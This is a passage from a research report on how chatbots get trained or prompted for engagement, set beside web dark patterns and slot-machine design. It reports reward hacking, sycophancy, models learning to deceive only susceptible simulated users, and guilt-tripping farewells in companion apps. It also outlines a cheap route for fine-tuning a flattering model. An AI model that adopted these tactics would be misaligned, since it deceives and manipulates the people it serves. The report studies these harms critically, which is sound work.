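| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, from 1 heart per thousand replies to roughly 1.28. The evidence for the 9.7% rise is fairly weak, with a confidence interval that only just excludes zero. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both Love-trained versions. The aggressive version also became less helpful, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's summary that the training maintained helpfulness and safety.

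The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks, though replies stayed about the same length. The aggressive version also tended to end conversations with farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". When one user typed gibberish, it responded with repeated goodbyes. People often tap a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one, and the model learned to produce the farewell without the good conversation before it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the model scores well in a way its developers did not want.

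This failure makes engagement training harder to detect. Both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A test based on attempts to prolong the conversation would have rated them as less engagement-seeking than the baseline, although Han and colleagues chose their target partly for its link with retention. The largest rises in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, so tests that cover those uses are more likely to show the change.

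OpenAI had a more public failure with user feedback. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so much that many found it absurd. One Reddit user posted a reply in which the model called a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius". OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement from that week, OpenAI attributed the problem to paying too much attention to short-term feedback.

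In a longer account, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison argued that the biggest mistake was in the testing. Automatic tests looked good, and the few users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

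The episode also shows how easily outsiders can misidentify the cause. They suspected the instruction in ChatGPT's system prompt to match the user's "vibe", which OpenAI removed that weekend. According to Willison, the company later confirmed that the phrase had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a stopgap during the withdrawal. OpenAI did not say in its account that it was trying to increase use. Training on thumbs-up ratings can make a model more flattering whether the developer wants longer conversations or happier customers.

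### Simulated audiences

Community publishers rarely have large amounts of user feedback to train on, but they can use another language model to simulate users. Two studies from 2025 used simulated users to test the effects of rewarding a model for their approval.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained small open models on conversations that simulated users had rated well or badly. The conversations included therapy-style chats and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to get good ratings by manipulation or deception. For example, a model might tell a user that a failed booking had gone through. In one therapy-style chat, a model advised a fictional recovering addict to take a small amount of methamphetamine to get through the working week.

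The team then made most of the users resistant to such tactics. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from what they wrote and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Training gives no reward for a tactic when it fails, so the model can learn to use it only on the people with whom it succeeds. This behaviour would barely change averages over a general audience, and an auditor who tests a model only with confident, well-informed users could miss it entirely.

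Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by mixing in ordinary safety training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leaving subtler manipulation. The study's main weakness is that the researchers designed the simulated users, including how the susceptible ones would respond. It shows what a model can learn when some users are susceptible and reward manipulation, but not how many real users are like that.

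*Moloch's Bargain*, by Batu El and James Zou, studied models competing for an audience instead of private approval. Models wrote sales pitches, election messages or social media posts, a simulated audience chose between rival versions, and training then favoured the winning ones. In the sales task, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In the election task, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. In the social media task, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

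The disinformation figure for social media is a relative change, which can be large when the starting rate is low. "Engagement" here means that a simulated reader preferred one post to another, so the experiment is closer to Chaiverse's side-by-side ranking than to a measure of retention. It is relevant to community releases mainly because a hobbyist with a decent graphics card could copy much of it, since the models had only about 8 billion weights and the method needed no human audience.

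### Training for warmth

A developer can also train a model directly on a style that seems likely to please, without measuring engagement. The clearest example is the Oxford warmth experiment, discussed above as a case of accidental sycophancy. Its final version is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026).

The original conversations were all with ChatGPT and covered technical, factual and creative requests as well as advice. GPT-4o rewrote the replies with more empathy, informality and validation, and was instructed to preserve their meaning and accuracy. Five models, ranging from Llama 8B to GPT-4o itself, learned this style. Most of the change in warmth happened in the first two passes through the data.

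The training data was designed to contain no new falsehoods, but the models became less accurate. Errors rose most on medical questions (8.6 percentage points) and common misconceptions (8.4), and less on conspiracy theories (5.4) and trivia (4.9). The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, higher than these averages. The warm models were also about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false beliefs. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the average gap in error rate between the warm and original models widened from 7.4 to 11.9 points, even without a false belief in the question.

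The researchers checked several other explanations. Warm replies were somewhat shorter, but adjusting for length removed very little of the effect. The comparison with cold-style training, which covers three models in the final version, still suggests that warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, causes the effect. The models had not become less capable overall either. All but the smallest did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and all refused harmful requests at similar rates. A publisher who ran only those tests would have seen little reason for concern.

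It is unclear why warmth has this effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, so a model that learns from human writing may associate kindness with softening the truth. The experiment shows that a dataset can change behaviour well beyond what its examples explicitly teach, but it did not measure engagement, so it cannot show that warm models keep people talking. Using a system prompt to tell a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

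### Preference data, AI judges and user profiles

The warmth and Love experiments each changed one thing at a time. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, compares several possible sources of sycophancy using the same test. Under this test, agreement is a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or some pushback, so models aren't penalised for confirming correct answers.

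The researchers first examined human preference data, a commonly suspected cause. In three public datasets, they compared how far the preferred and rejected replies validated the user. The preferred reply was somewhat more often the more validating one than the less validating one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in votes from the Chatbot Arena website and 1.5 in a dataset called Community Alignment. Much of this was harmless, since people often preferred agreement with true claims. The datasets differed sharply in the cases that matter most, when users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims. In these cases, preferences favoured validation by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but went against it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

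These results weaken the claim that people's taste for flattery explains most sycophancy, and fit reasonably well with Yang and colleagues' finding that much of it appears before preference training. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the labels without training models on them. A weak average signal can still matter, because training applies it repeatedly. Someone building a companion from the most validating part of such a dataset would also get a much stronger signal than the average suggests.

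The team next studied AI judges, language models that score replies against written criteria. These appeal to small developers because they replace human raters. The team asked a model to write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the criteria rewarded sycophancy anyway. The supportiveness criteria favoured replies to users that "validate their views", and the social harmony criteria favoured avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong.

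The researchers then used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20 such values, once with criteria that promoted the value and once with criteria that promoted its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria promoted the value and 36.9% when they promoted its opposite, compared with 37.9% under a neutral judge. The gap was small, but it appeared for all 20 values and grew as training continued. For supportiveness, it reached 6 percentage points. The researchers had picked values likely to cause problems, and a random selection gave mixed results, so training with an AI judge will not always make a model sycophantic. Publishers who use an AI judge to reward "supportive" replies should probably check its criteria first.

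The largest effect came from personalisation, which involves no training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph description of the user just before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of a different person had little effect, so the extra text was not the cause. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the description from the message. OpenAI similarly said in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

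This study used synthetic users, and real memory systems store patchier information. But companion apps commonly keep information about their users, because forgetting it would make them poor companions. The same downloaded model could therefore be noticeably more agreeable in an app with memory than in an auditor's test without it.

### What each route needs and leaves behind

The methods differ most in whether they need real users and whether they alter the weights.

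| Route | Data needed | Cost to a small developer | Trace in the published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting among drafts | Usage logs, or Chai's public dataset | A small reward model, plus several drafts for every reply | None, unless the developer trains on the winning drafts |
| Reinforcement learning on user signals | Logs or reactions from a live app | High at Meta's scale, much lower for a small model | A change in behaviour, though not always the one the signal suggests |
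| Training on simulated users | Prompts and a second model to play the audience | Moderate, and no app needed | A change that may appear only with susceptible users |
| Selecting among versions, as in Chaiverse | A score for each version | The cost of training several versions | Whatever the winning version learned, with no record of the losers |
| Supervised fine-tuning on a style | From about 1,600 conversations | Low | A broad change, with no sign of why the publisher wanted it |
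| AI judge with written criteria | Prompts and criteria | Moderate, since a model must score every reply | A small change in the Meta study |
| Prompt or user profile | A paragraph of text | Almost nothing | None |

Most hobbyists probably can't afford to copy Meta's Love training closely. Each run took 256 high-end H100 processors one to two days, or roughly 6,000 to 12,000 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, each version would cost $12,000 to $25,000, excluding the cost of collecting reactions. Ibrahim and colleagues trained each of their open models with small adapters on only two or three H100s. Training a companion adapter can cost even less, and the run for Ember cost $2.

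Supervised fine-tuning is therefore the most likely route for a community publisher who wants to make a clingy or flattering model. The publisher can ask a large commercial model to write a few thousand conversations in the desired style and train on them the same evening. Researchers also use supervised fine-tuning to plant such behaviour in models for testing detection methods. Since the behaviour goes into the weights, anyone who downloads the model can look for it.

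A more calculating publisher could combine two of the routes. Chai released its models, code and dataset. The publisher could have an open chatbot write four replies to each of 10,000 prompts, score all 40,000 with a reward model trained on Chai's data, and fine-tune the chatbot on the highest-scoring reply to each prompt. The publisher wouldn't need to run an app or recruit testers, and the training set would look like ordinary chat.

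How well this would work is uncertain. Chai's users were talking to a much weaker chatbot in 2023, so a reward model trained on their reactions may score a modern chatbot's replies inaccurately. Its success with Pygmalion suggests that a publisher could reuse it with another chatbot, but Pygmalion and Chai's chatbot were both fine-tunes of GPT-J. Some of the gain might also disappear when the chatbot generates a single reply instead of four from which the best is chosen.

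## Dark patterns on websites and in conversation

Researchers use the term "dark patterns" for web designs that steer people into purchases and subscriptions, a practice that long predates chatbots trained on usage logs. They have counted these designs, sorted them into types and measured how well some of them work. Their methods apply only partly to chatbots, because a website shows much the same page to everyone, while a model writes a new reply each time.

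### What makes a design a dark pattern

Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for "tricks used in websites and apps" that make people do things they didn't mean to, such as signing up for something. One of the 12 types he listed is confirmshaming, in which a site makes refusal embarrassing, for example by labelling the button that declines a discount "No thanks, I hate saving money".

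In 2018, Gray and colleagues built a taxonomy of dark patterns from examples that people had posted on Twitter, with categories such as nagging, sneaking and obstruction (making an action harder than it needs to be). They defined dark patterns as deceptive, intentional and harmful to users. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) used a broader definition, which also includes designs that benefit the service by coercing or steering people into decisions they might not otherwise make, even without deception.

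*What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, 2021) compared 19 definitions of dark patterns from researchers, regulators and lawmakers. Eight involved the designer's intent, four harm to users and four a benefit to the service. Some definitions didn't fit their own examples. Gray and colleagues, for instance, required deception but included nagging, which can be honest.

Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer used philosophy to distinguish dark patterns from persuasion. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's conscious judgement, coercion uses force or threats, and manipulation subverts the person's decision-making. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. The answer matters for chatbots because a companion that begs a user to stay is openly trying to prolong the conversation.

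Some subscriptions take one click to start and a phone call to cancel. If the company discloses this clearly, nobody is deceived, but the design still makes it harder for customers to act on their own decisions, so it fails a test based on autonomy. Whether it fails a test based on harm depends on how many people pay for months they didn't want. A test based on deception is the easiest to apply, but it misses too much. The autonomy test comes closest to capturing what most people find objectionable. Experiments can partly measure the loss of autonomy by comparing people's choices under a manipulative design and a plain one. However, a good advertisement would also change people's choices, so researchers still have to judge how the design achieved its effect.

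### Evidence from shopping sites

Mathur and colleagues studied how common dark patterns were. They built software that visited about 53,000 product pages on 11,286 English-language shopping sites, put items in the basket, tried to reach the checkout and collected some 13 million pieces of text. The team removed duplicates, grouped similar pieces into 10,277 clusters and read through these for suspicious wording.

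"Dark Patterns at Scale" reports 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 shopping sites, about 11% of the sites checked. More popular sites were more likely to have them. The most common type was a message that stock was running low, with 632 instances, followed by countdown timers, with 393. To find out which timers were fake, software revisited the sites every four hours for five days. In 157 cases, the timer restarted with the same offer or the offer was still available after the timer ran out.

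The 11% figure is a lower bound, because the software analysed only text and would usually have missed tricks that depend on colour or layout. In a trial, it also failed to reach the checkout on about a third of the pages. However, the team could show deception in only 234 of the 1,818 patterns. A low-stock message, for example, may be true, and would then count as a dark pattern only under a broader definition.

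Twenty-two outside companies supplied dark patterns to online shops as ready-made plug-ins. Of the 16 or so shops with fake stock counts that were random or followed a schedule, half used such plug-ins, so a shopkeeper could install a misleading message without writing it. Someone who runs a chatbot on a stranger's fine-tune may know equally little about what they have installed.

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) tested whether dark patterns work, which counting them doesn't show. It used large samples of American adults, weighted to resemble the online population. Participants answered what appeared to be an ordinary survey about privacy. Near the end, the researchers told them that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan, and participants believed their own money was at stake. The researchers randomly varied how hard it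 was to decline the plan.

People who saw mild dark patterns were more than twice as likely to stay enrolled as those who saw none, and people who saw aggressive ones were almost four times as likely. Mild patterns also provoked less anger than aggressive ones, according to the University of Chicago Law School, where Strahilevitz teaches. A company might therefore prefer mild patterns, which win many extra customers while losing little goodwill. The plan was fictitious, so the experiment could not measure how many people would have cancelled once the bills arrived.

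### Designs that remove stopping points

Other designs are meant to take up people's time rather than their money. Autoplay starts a new video when the last one ends, so viewing continues if the user does nothing. Infinite scroll keeps adding posts, which removes the end of the feed, where the user might have stopped. Neither makes a false statement or takes away a choice. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* describes such designs as affecting people's sense of time and of the choices open to them.

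Features such as autoplay are harder to classify than a fake timer, because many people are glad when the next episode starts. An older taxonomy of app designs counts a feature as a "temporal" dark pattern if, among other things, it leaves users feeling that they have wasted their time. The test is sensible, but it requires asking users.

The closest chatbot equivalent of autoplay is a reply that ends by offering more, though the user normally still has to write something before the model replies again. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT hinting at a piece of information and adding, "If you want, I'll tell you what it is", and compares this to infinite scroll. A follow-up question can also be useful, as when a chatbot needs a room's dimensions before recommending furniture, but withholding an answer it could already have given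 is harder to defend.

### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, which they rarely do with a video feed. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewell phrases. They found at least one of these phrases in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in the other two sets. In very long conversations, the share could exceed half. A farewell therefore gives an app a clear signal that an engaged user is about to leave.

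The team tested six popular companion apps 200 times each, with GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people independently classified the app's reply. No human users took part in this audit, although the paper's abstract refers to "real farewells".

The replies were manipulative in 59% of tests on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The widely quoted 37% is the average for these five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, is designed for wellbeing and gave no manipulative replies; including it lowers the average to 31%.

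De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies at random, and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table combines results from the audit and this experiment.

| Tactic | Wording in the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages after the reply | Average seconds after the reply |
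|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral farewell) | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Implying emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Pressing for an answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
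| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Ignoring the farewell | Not tested | 3% | – | – |

The audit percentages add up to more than 100 because some replies used more than one tactic. All five tactics tested increased engagement. The fear-of-missing-out reply worked best, and the 14-fold increase in the paper's headline claim is in the number of messages it drew. Time in the chat rose about sixfold, an extra 82 seconds.

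Curiosity explained much of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out reply, and anger led people to send more messages in general. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, including one who reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

The comparison with a neutral farewell may exaggerate the role of manipulation, because "Goodbye and take care" closes the conversation while all the manipulative replies invite a response. A friendly question such as "Same time tomorrow?" might also have drawn an extra message, but the team didn't test one. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the fear-of-missing-out reply was about as effective after five minutes of chat as after 15, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on an established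 bond.

In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated the company behind it. Replies that used restraint or emotional neglect made people more inclined to stop using the app and warn others about it. The fear-of-missing-out reply had no detectable effect on either, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. This tactic was effective but drew little backlash, as with the mild designs in the identity-theft experiment.

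Differences between apps are weak evidence of how their models were trained. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, De Freitas and colleagues chose popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous lover may well grab the user's arm. Chai openly trains its models for engagement, yet of the five commercial apps that gave manipulative replies, it gave them least often. Clingy farewells are therefore an unreliable sign of engagement training. The team leaves open whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, developers' prompts or side effects of fine-tuning.

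Four exchanges also can't show what happens in a long relationship. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most also shared parts of their chats. Some companions coaxed them to keep talking or claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The study was small, and the researchers recruited partly from people who had posted about their relationships online, so it can't show how common such behaviour is.

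### What carries over to chatbots

Joshi and colleagues wrote their report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights organisation. They reviewed existing taxonomies of dark patterns, kept the types that could apply to chatbots and looked for examples. The resulting list has 37 patterns in five groups: exploiting data and memory, misleading information, reducing autonomy to increase engagement, false emotional connection and pressure to spend money.

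The list shows what to look for, but not how often each pattern occurs. Some entries are hypothetical. The researchers had no evidence, for example, of companies targeting users at vulnerable moments, and had not seen a chatbot demand payment to preserve a user's chat history. A collection of examples also cannot establish Luria's claim, in 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative 'Dark Patterns' of AI Chatbots*, that dark patterns shape interactions with "all the major AI chatbot interfaces".

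Many of the 37 patterns are part of the app and would disappear if someone downloaded only the model. Replika rewards users who log in every day, and an app called Cute AI labels its exit button "still leave cruelly". In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) worked through five popular companion apps from sign-up to cancellation and found dark patterns in all of them. One of the apps, HiWaifu, suggested similar characters whenever the user closed a chat.

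Other patterns can be part of the model itself. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) uses the term "LLM dark patterns" only for manipulation through conversation. There, confirmshaming takes the form of a farewell meant to make the user feel guilty for leaving, and the equivalent of a teaser for paid content is a promise to tell the user one more secret. Fine-tuning can teach a model to do either.

These habits are harder to find than their counterparts on websites. A crawler can read a countdown timer on a page and wait to see whether the offer expires. A model's weights contain no readable instruction to manipulate users, and the behaviour appears only when the model generates text, and then only in some conversations. If a model gives a manipulative reply to 13.5% of farewells, the rate on Chai, an auditor who says goodbye in ten separate conversations has a 23% chance of seeing no manipulative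 replies (0.865¹⁰ ≈ 0.23). If the rate is 1%, the auditor needs about 300 farewells for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Testers can at least repeat tests easily on a downloaded model, and standard prompt sets such as DarkBench let them compare models. But repetition won't help if a model pleads only with susceptible users, as some models trained on simulated users learned to do.

### Is sycophancy a dark pattern?

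Joshi and colleagues include sycophancy in their list and describe it as new to chatbots. The software engineer Sean Goedecke had made a similar argument during the 2025 controversy over GPT-4o. In *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, he wrote that constant praise from a model leads people to spend more time talking to it, much as a hard-to-cancel subscription keeps them paying.

Some readers objected that this behaviour had emerged from training and that AI companies had not chosen it. Goedecke replied that dark patterns can be accidental, since a customer who can't unsubscribe doesn't care whether someone broke the button on purpose, and that sycophancy is largely deliberate anyway, because companies want high benchmark scores and loyal users.

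His first answer is stronger. Rauh and colleagues use a definition that applies "regardless of designer intent", and there is good reason to do the same in a test meant to protect users. Luguri and Strahilevitz, by contrast, define dark patterns as the work of designers who "knowingly" confuse or manipulate people. Even under their definition, a company that learns its button is broken and doesn't fix it has arguably made a choice.

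The second answer depends on evidence that is usually missing. Goedecke quotes an industry insider who attributed "extreme sycophancy" training to users' dislike of critical descriptions of themselves. If that is right, the flattery was deliberate, but it was meant to avoid giving offence rather than to prolong conversations. Designers may also give little thought to the effects of a human-like manner, which they often see as merely "nice to have", according to *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026). The tests on small open models also showed that much sycophancy is present before preference training begins.

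Even if a dark pattern need not be intentional, it must still benefit whoever is responsible for the design. A company that sells subscriptions can profit from flattery it never planned. A hobbyist who gives away an adapter usually gains nothing when a stranger chats for an extra hour, so flattery inherited from the base model is better described as a defect in that release. If a companion app then uses the adapter and earns money from the longer chats, the same flattery can become a dark pattern in the app, even though the weights have not changed.

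## Gambling machines: design features, evidence of harm and product tests

For decades, gambling regulators have tested slot machines before allowing casinos to use them. They can make a manufacturer hand over the program, and some now ban features that they think keep people playing too long. This testing is a useful precedent for testing chatbots if those features do have that effect and chatbots have similar ones.

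Researchers call the built-in features of a gambling product, such as how fast it plays, how often it pays and what the player sees after a loss, its structural characteristics. *Addiction by Design* (2012), the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll's study of machine gambling in Las Vegas, describes how the industry tuned these features to increase "time on device". Buttons replaced levers, players no longer had to feed in coins, and frequent small wins made their money last longer. Many of the regular players she interviewed said they played less to win than to stay in an absorbed state they called the zone. Many of her interviewees had gambling problems, so they may not represent ordinary players. Her account shows what designers were trying to achieve, but experiments are needed to show which features actually keep people playing.

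### Unpredictable rewards

A slot machine pays at random. If the chance of a win is 1 in 5 on every play, a player wins once every five plays on average, but earlier losses don't change the chance on the next play. Any ten plays will all be losses about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), so a player who loses ten times in a row can't easily tell whether the machine has stopped paying. If it had paid on exactly every fifth play, the player would quickly notice when it stopped. Psychologists think this is partly why unpredictable rewards produce persistent behaviour.

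In *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) trained eight pigeons to peck at a simple slot machine that gave food on a random fifth of plays. After the food stopped without warning, the birds pecked an average of 613 times over five sessions under one set of losing displays and 784 times under another. The experiment had no group with predictable rewards, so it doesn't prove that unpredictability made the birds persist.

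Evidence from gamblers is mixed. *The relationship between structural characteristics and gambling behaviour* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) reviews a Norwegian study of 31,109 people who played video lottery terminals, which are similar to slot machines. People placed more bets on games that paid out often and returned a larger share of the money bet, and fewer on games with large wins. But players chose their own games, so these features may not have caused the difference, and another study in the review found no link between rewards and gambling behaviour.

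### Speed of play and autoplay

Faster games give players less time to reflect between bets and deliver more wins per minute. They also cost more:

Expected loss per hour = stake × (1 − share of stakes paid back) × plays per hour

A player who stakes £1 every five seconds on a game that pays back 96% of stakes loses an average of £28.80 an hour. Playing every 2.5 seconds doubles the average loss to £57.60 an hour.

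*The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2017) reviewed 11 studies. Gamblers generally found faster games more exciting, and people with gambling problems found them especially appealing. In a Danish laboratory study, 15 problem gamblers and 15 other gamblers played a machine with a two-second cycle. Nine of the problem gamblers kept playing until the researchers told them to stop, compared with one of the others. This result compares two groups of gamblers and doesn't show how many would have stopped at a slower speed.

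In the largest test of speed in real gambling venues, which the review includes, Sharpe and colleagues observed 779 gamblers on machines with cycles of 3.5 or five seconds. Speed made no significant difference to how long they played, how many bets they placed or how much they lost. The difference in speed may have been too small to matter, but a laboratory study that compared five-second cycles with 15-second ones also found no significant difference in time or money spent. People in the faster group did play more games, and they underestimated how many.

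Speed may still affect self-control. *The Relationship Between Gambling Event Frequency, Motor Response Inhibition, Arousal* (Harris, Gous and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 50 regular gamblers without gambling problems played a simulated slot machine for real money at five speeds. Participants had to hold back a response whenever a certain colour appeared. They did significantly worse at faster speeds, according to Nottingham Trent University's *High speed gambling reduces self-control even among non-problem gamblers, experimental study shows* (2020). This supports the idea that speed interferes with stopping, although holding back a button press is very different from ending a gambling session.

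With autoplay, a player sets the stake once and the software places one bet after another, so the player no longer decides whether to play each game. About Manchester, a local news site, reported that the Gambling Commission, which regulates gambling in Great Britain, banned autoplay from online slots on the grounds that players can lose track of their play. That is plausible, but the Commission introduced several other rules at the same time, so the later fall in intense play can't show how much the autoplay ban contributed.

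### Near misses

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries followed by a lemon. A near miss in basketball can help a player aim the next shot, but one on a slot machine gives no useful information because each result is independent of the last. The psychologist B.F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses, which cost the machine's owner nothing, still encourage people to keep playing because players come to associate the first two symbols with winning.

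The best-known supporting experiment is by Kassinove and Schare. Participants played a simulated four-reel machine for money, with near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of plays. The researchers then removed all wins and near misses and counted how many more times people played. The averages were 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 respectively, which suggested that 30% was the most effective rate. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* still presents this result as established.

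Pisklak and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this finding. Players within each group varied so much that a few very persistent ones could have raised the 30% group's average. The test phase also contained no near misses, so it is unclear why their earlier frequency should have mattered. Only one of three later experiments by Ghezzi and colleagues had a positive result, and in that one the most effective near-miss rate was 66%.

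A second influential study, by Côté and colleagues, has a different flaw. Players saw 12 near misses and nine wins before the wins stopped, and those who continued to see near misses played for longer. But every win in the first phase came straight after a near miss, so a near miss meant a 75% chance of winning on the next play (9 ÷ 12), which is not how casino machines work. Players may have continued for longer because they had learned that near misses predicted wins.

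Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests. In one, 296 students played a machine with three coloured circles, and 178 continued past the 300th play, when wins stopped. Some of these students then saw near misses in place of wins, and the rest saw a less suggestive kind of loss. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they kept playing. Similar tests with pigeons also found no significant difference.

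These results don't prove that near misses have no effect. Each play cost the students five cents and had a one-in-five chance of paying 40, so they gained three cents a play on average until the wins stopped, whereas casino players lose money on average. In another experiment, the researchers taught pigeons to associate a signal with food and confirmed that they had learned the association, but the signal didn't keep them pecking after the food stopped either. This kind of test may therefore be a poor way to detect a near-miss effect. If so, both the positive and negative findings are less informative.

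Near misses do seem to affect how people feel. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 51 studies, 41 of which covered near misses. Most of the studies that measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal, found that it rose after a near miss, and nine studies found a greater wish to continue or more persistence. But only three, including the two disputed experiments, found longer sessions, and three others found no effect on the number of plays. Arousal and a stated wish to continue are therefore weak substitutes for measuring whether people stay longer.

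### Losses presented as wins

Many modern machines let people bet on 20 or more lines at once. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* gives the example of a player who bets one cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back. The player has lost five cents, but the machine plays winning sounds and animations. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

The proposed mechanism is that players misjudge the money and also become excited. Some researchers think arousal is the main reward in regular gambling. *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* describes experiments in which wins produced larger skin responses than losses, and larger wins produced larger responses. A machine that presents a loss as a win might produce some of the same excitement.

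There is better evidence that players overestimate how often they win when losses are disguised. Five of the 11 studies of disguised losses that Barton and colleagues reviewed found this. In one experiment, 94% of players preferred a multiline game, but such games differ from single-line ones in other ways too, so disguised losses may not explain all of that preference. The results for arousal were less consistent, and at least one study found no increase in skin conductance.

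The sounds seem to cause some of the confusion. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, had a simulated machine play a negative sound after disguised losses. Players normally pause longer after a win than after a loss. With the negative sound, their pauses after disguised losses became more like those after ordinary losses. The payouts had not changed, so a regulator could reduce the deception without changing the odds.

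### The Nevada near-miss dispute

On old mechanical slot machines, the reels determined the odds. A machine with three reels and 22 positions on each had 22³ = 10,648 possible results, so the rarest jackpot came up once in 10,648 plays on average. In 1983 Nevada approved machines in which a computer chose the result from longer "virtual" reels and the physical reels only displayed it. Harrigan (2007), in *Slot Machines*, gives an example in which the highest-paying symbol fills two of the 22 positions on a physical reel (9.1%) but two of 64 on the virtual one (3.1%). If all three reels had this layout, a player counting symbols would expect three in a row about once in 1,331 plays, but they would actually come up about once in 32,768.

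Competing manufacturers objected at the 1983 hearing. Ray Pike, the lawyer for International Game Technology (IGT), said that showing jackpot symbols above and below the winning line more often than they really came up would be "false advertising". He added that IGT would want to do the same if regulators allowed it.

Manufacturers soon surrounded the jackpot symbol with extra blank positions on the virtual reel, a technique called clustering. In one 72-position example from Harrigan, the symbol landed on the winning line once in every 72 plays on average and narrowly missed it ten times, five just above the line and five just below.

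Universal, a Japanese-owned manufacturer, used another method. Its program first determined at random whether the player had won. If not, it showed one of a set of losing displays, many with jackpot symbols on the winning line itself. This changed only how the losses looked and left the odds exactly as approved.

Nevada's regulators ruled against Universal after hearings in 1988 and 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says*, the Nevada Gaming Commission voted 4 to 1 that the machines were too misleading, and Universal had to alter nearly 10% of the state's 122,000 slot machines. Universal's lawyer argued that every manufacturer used near misses. Pike, again speaking for IGT, agreed that his company put "subliminal inducements" above and below the pay line, but said it hadn't "toyed with the pay line".

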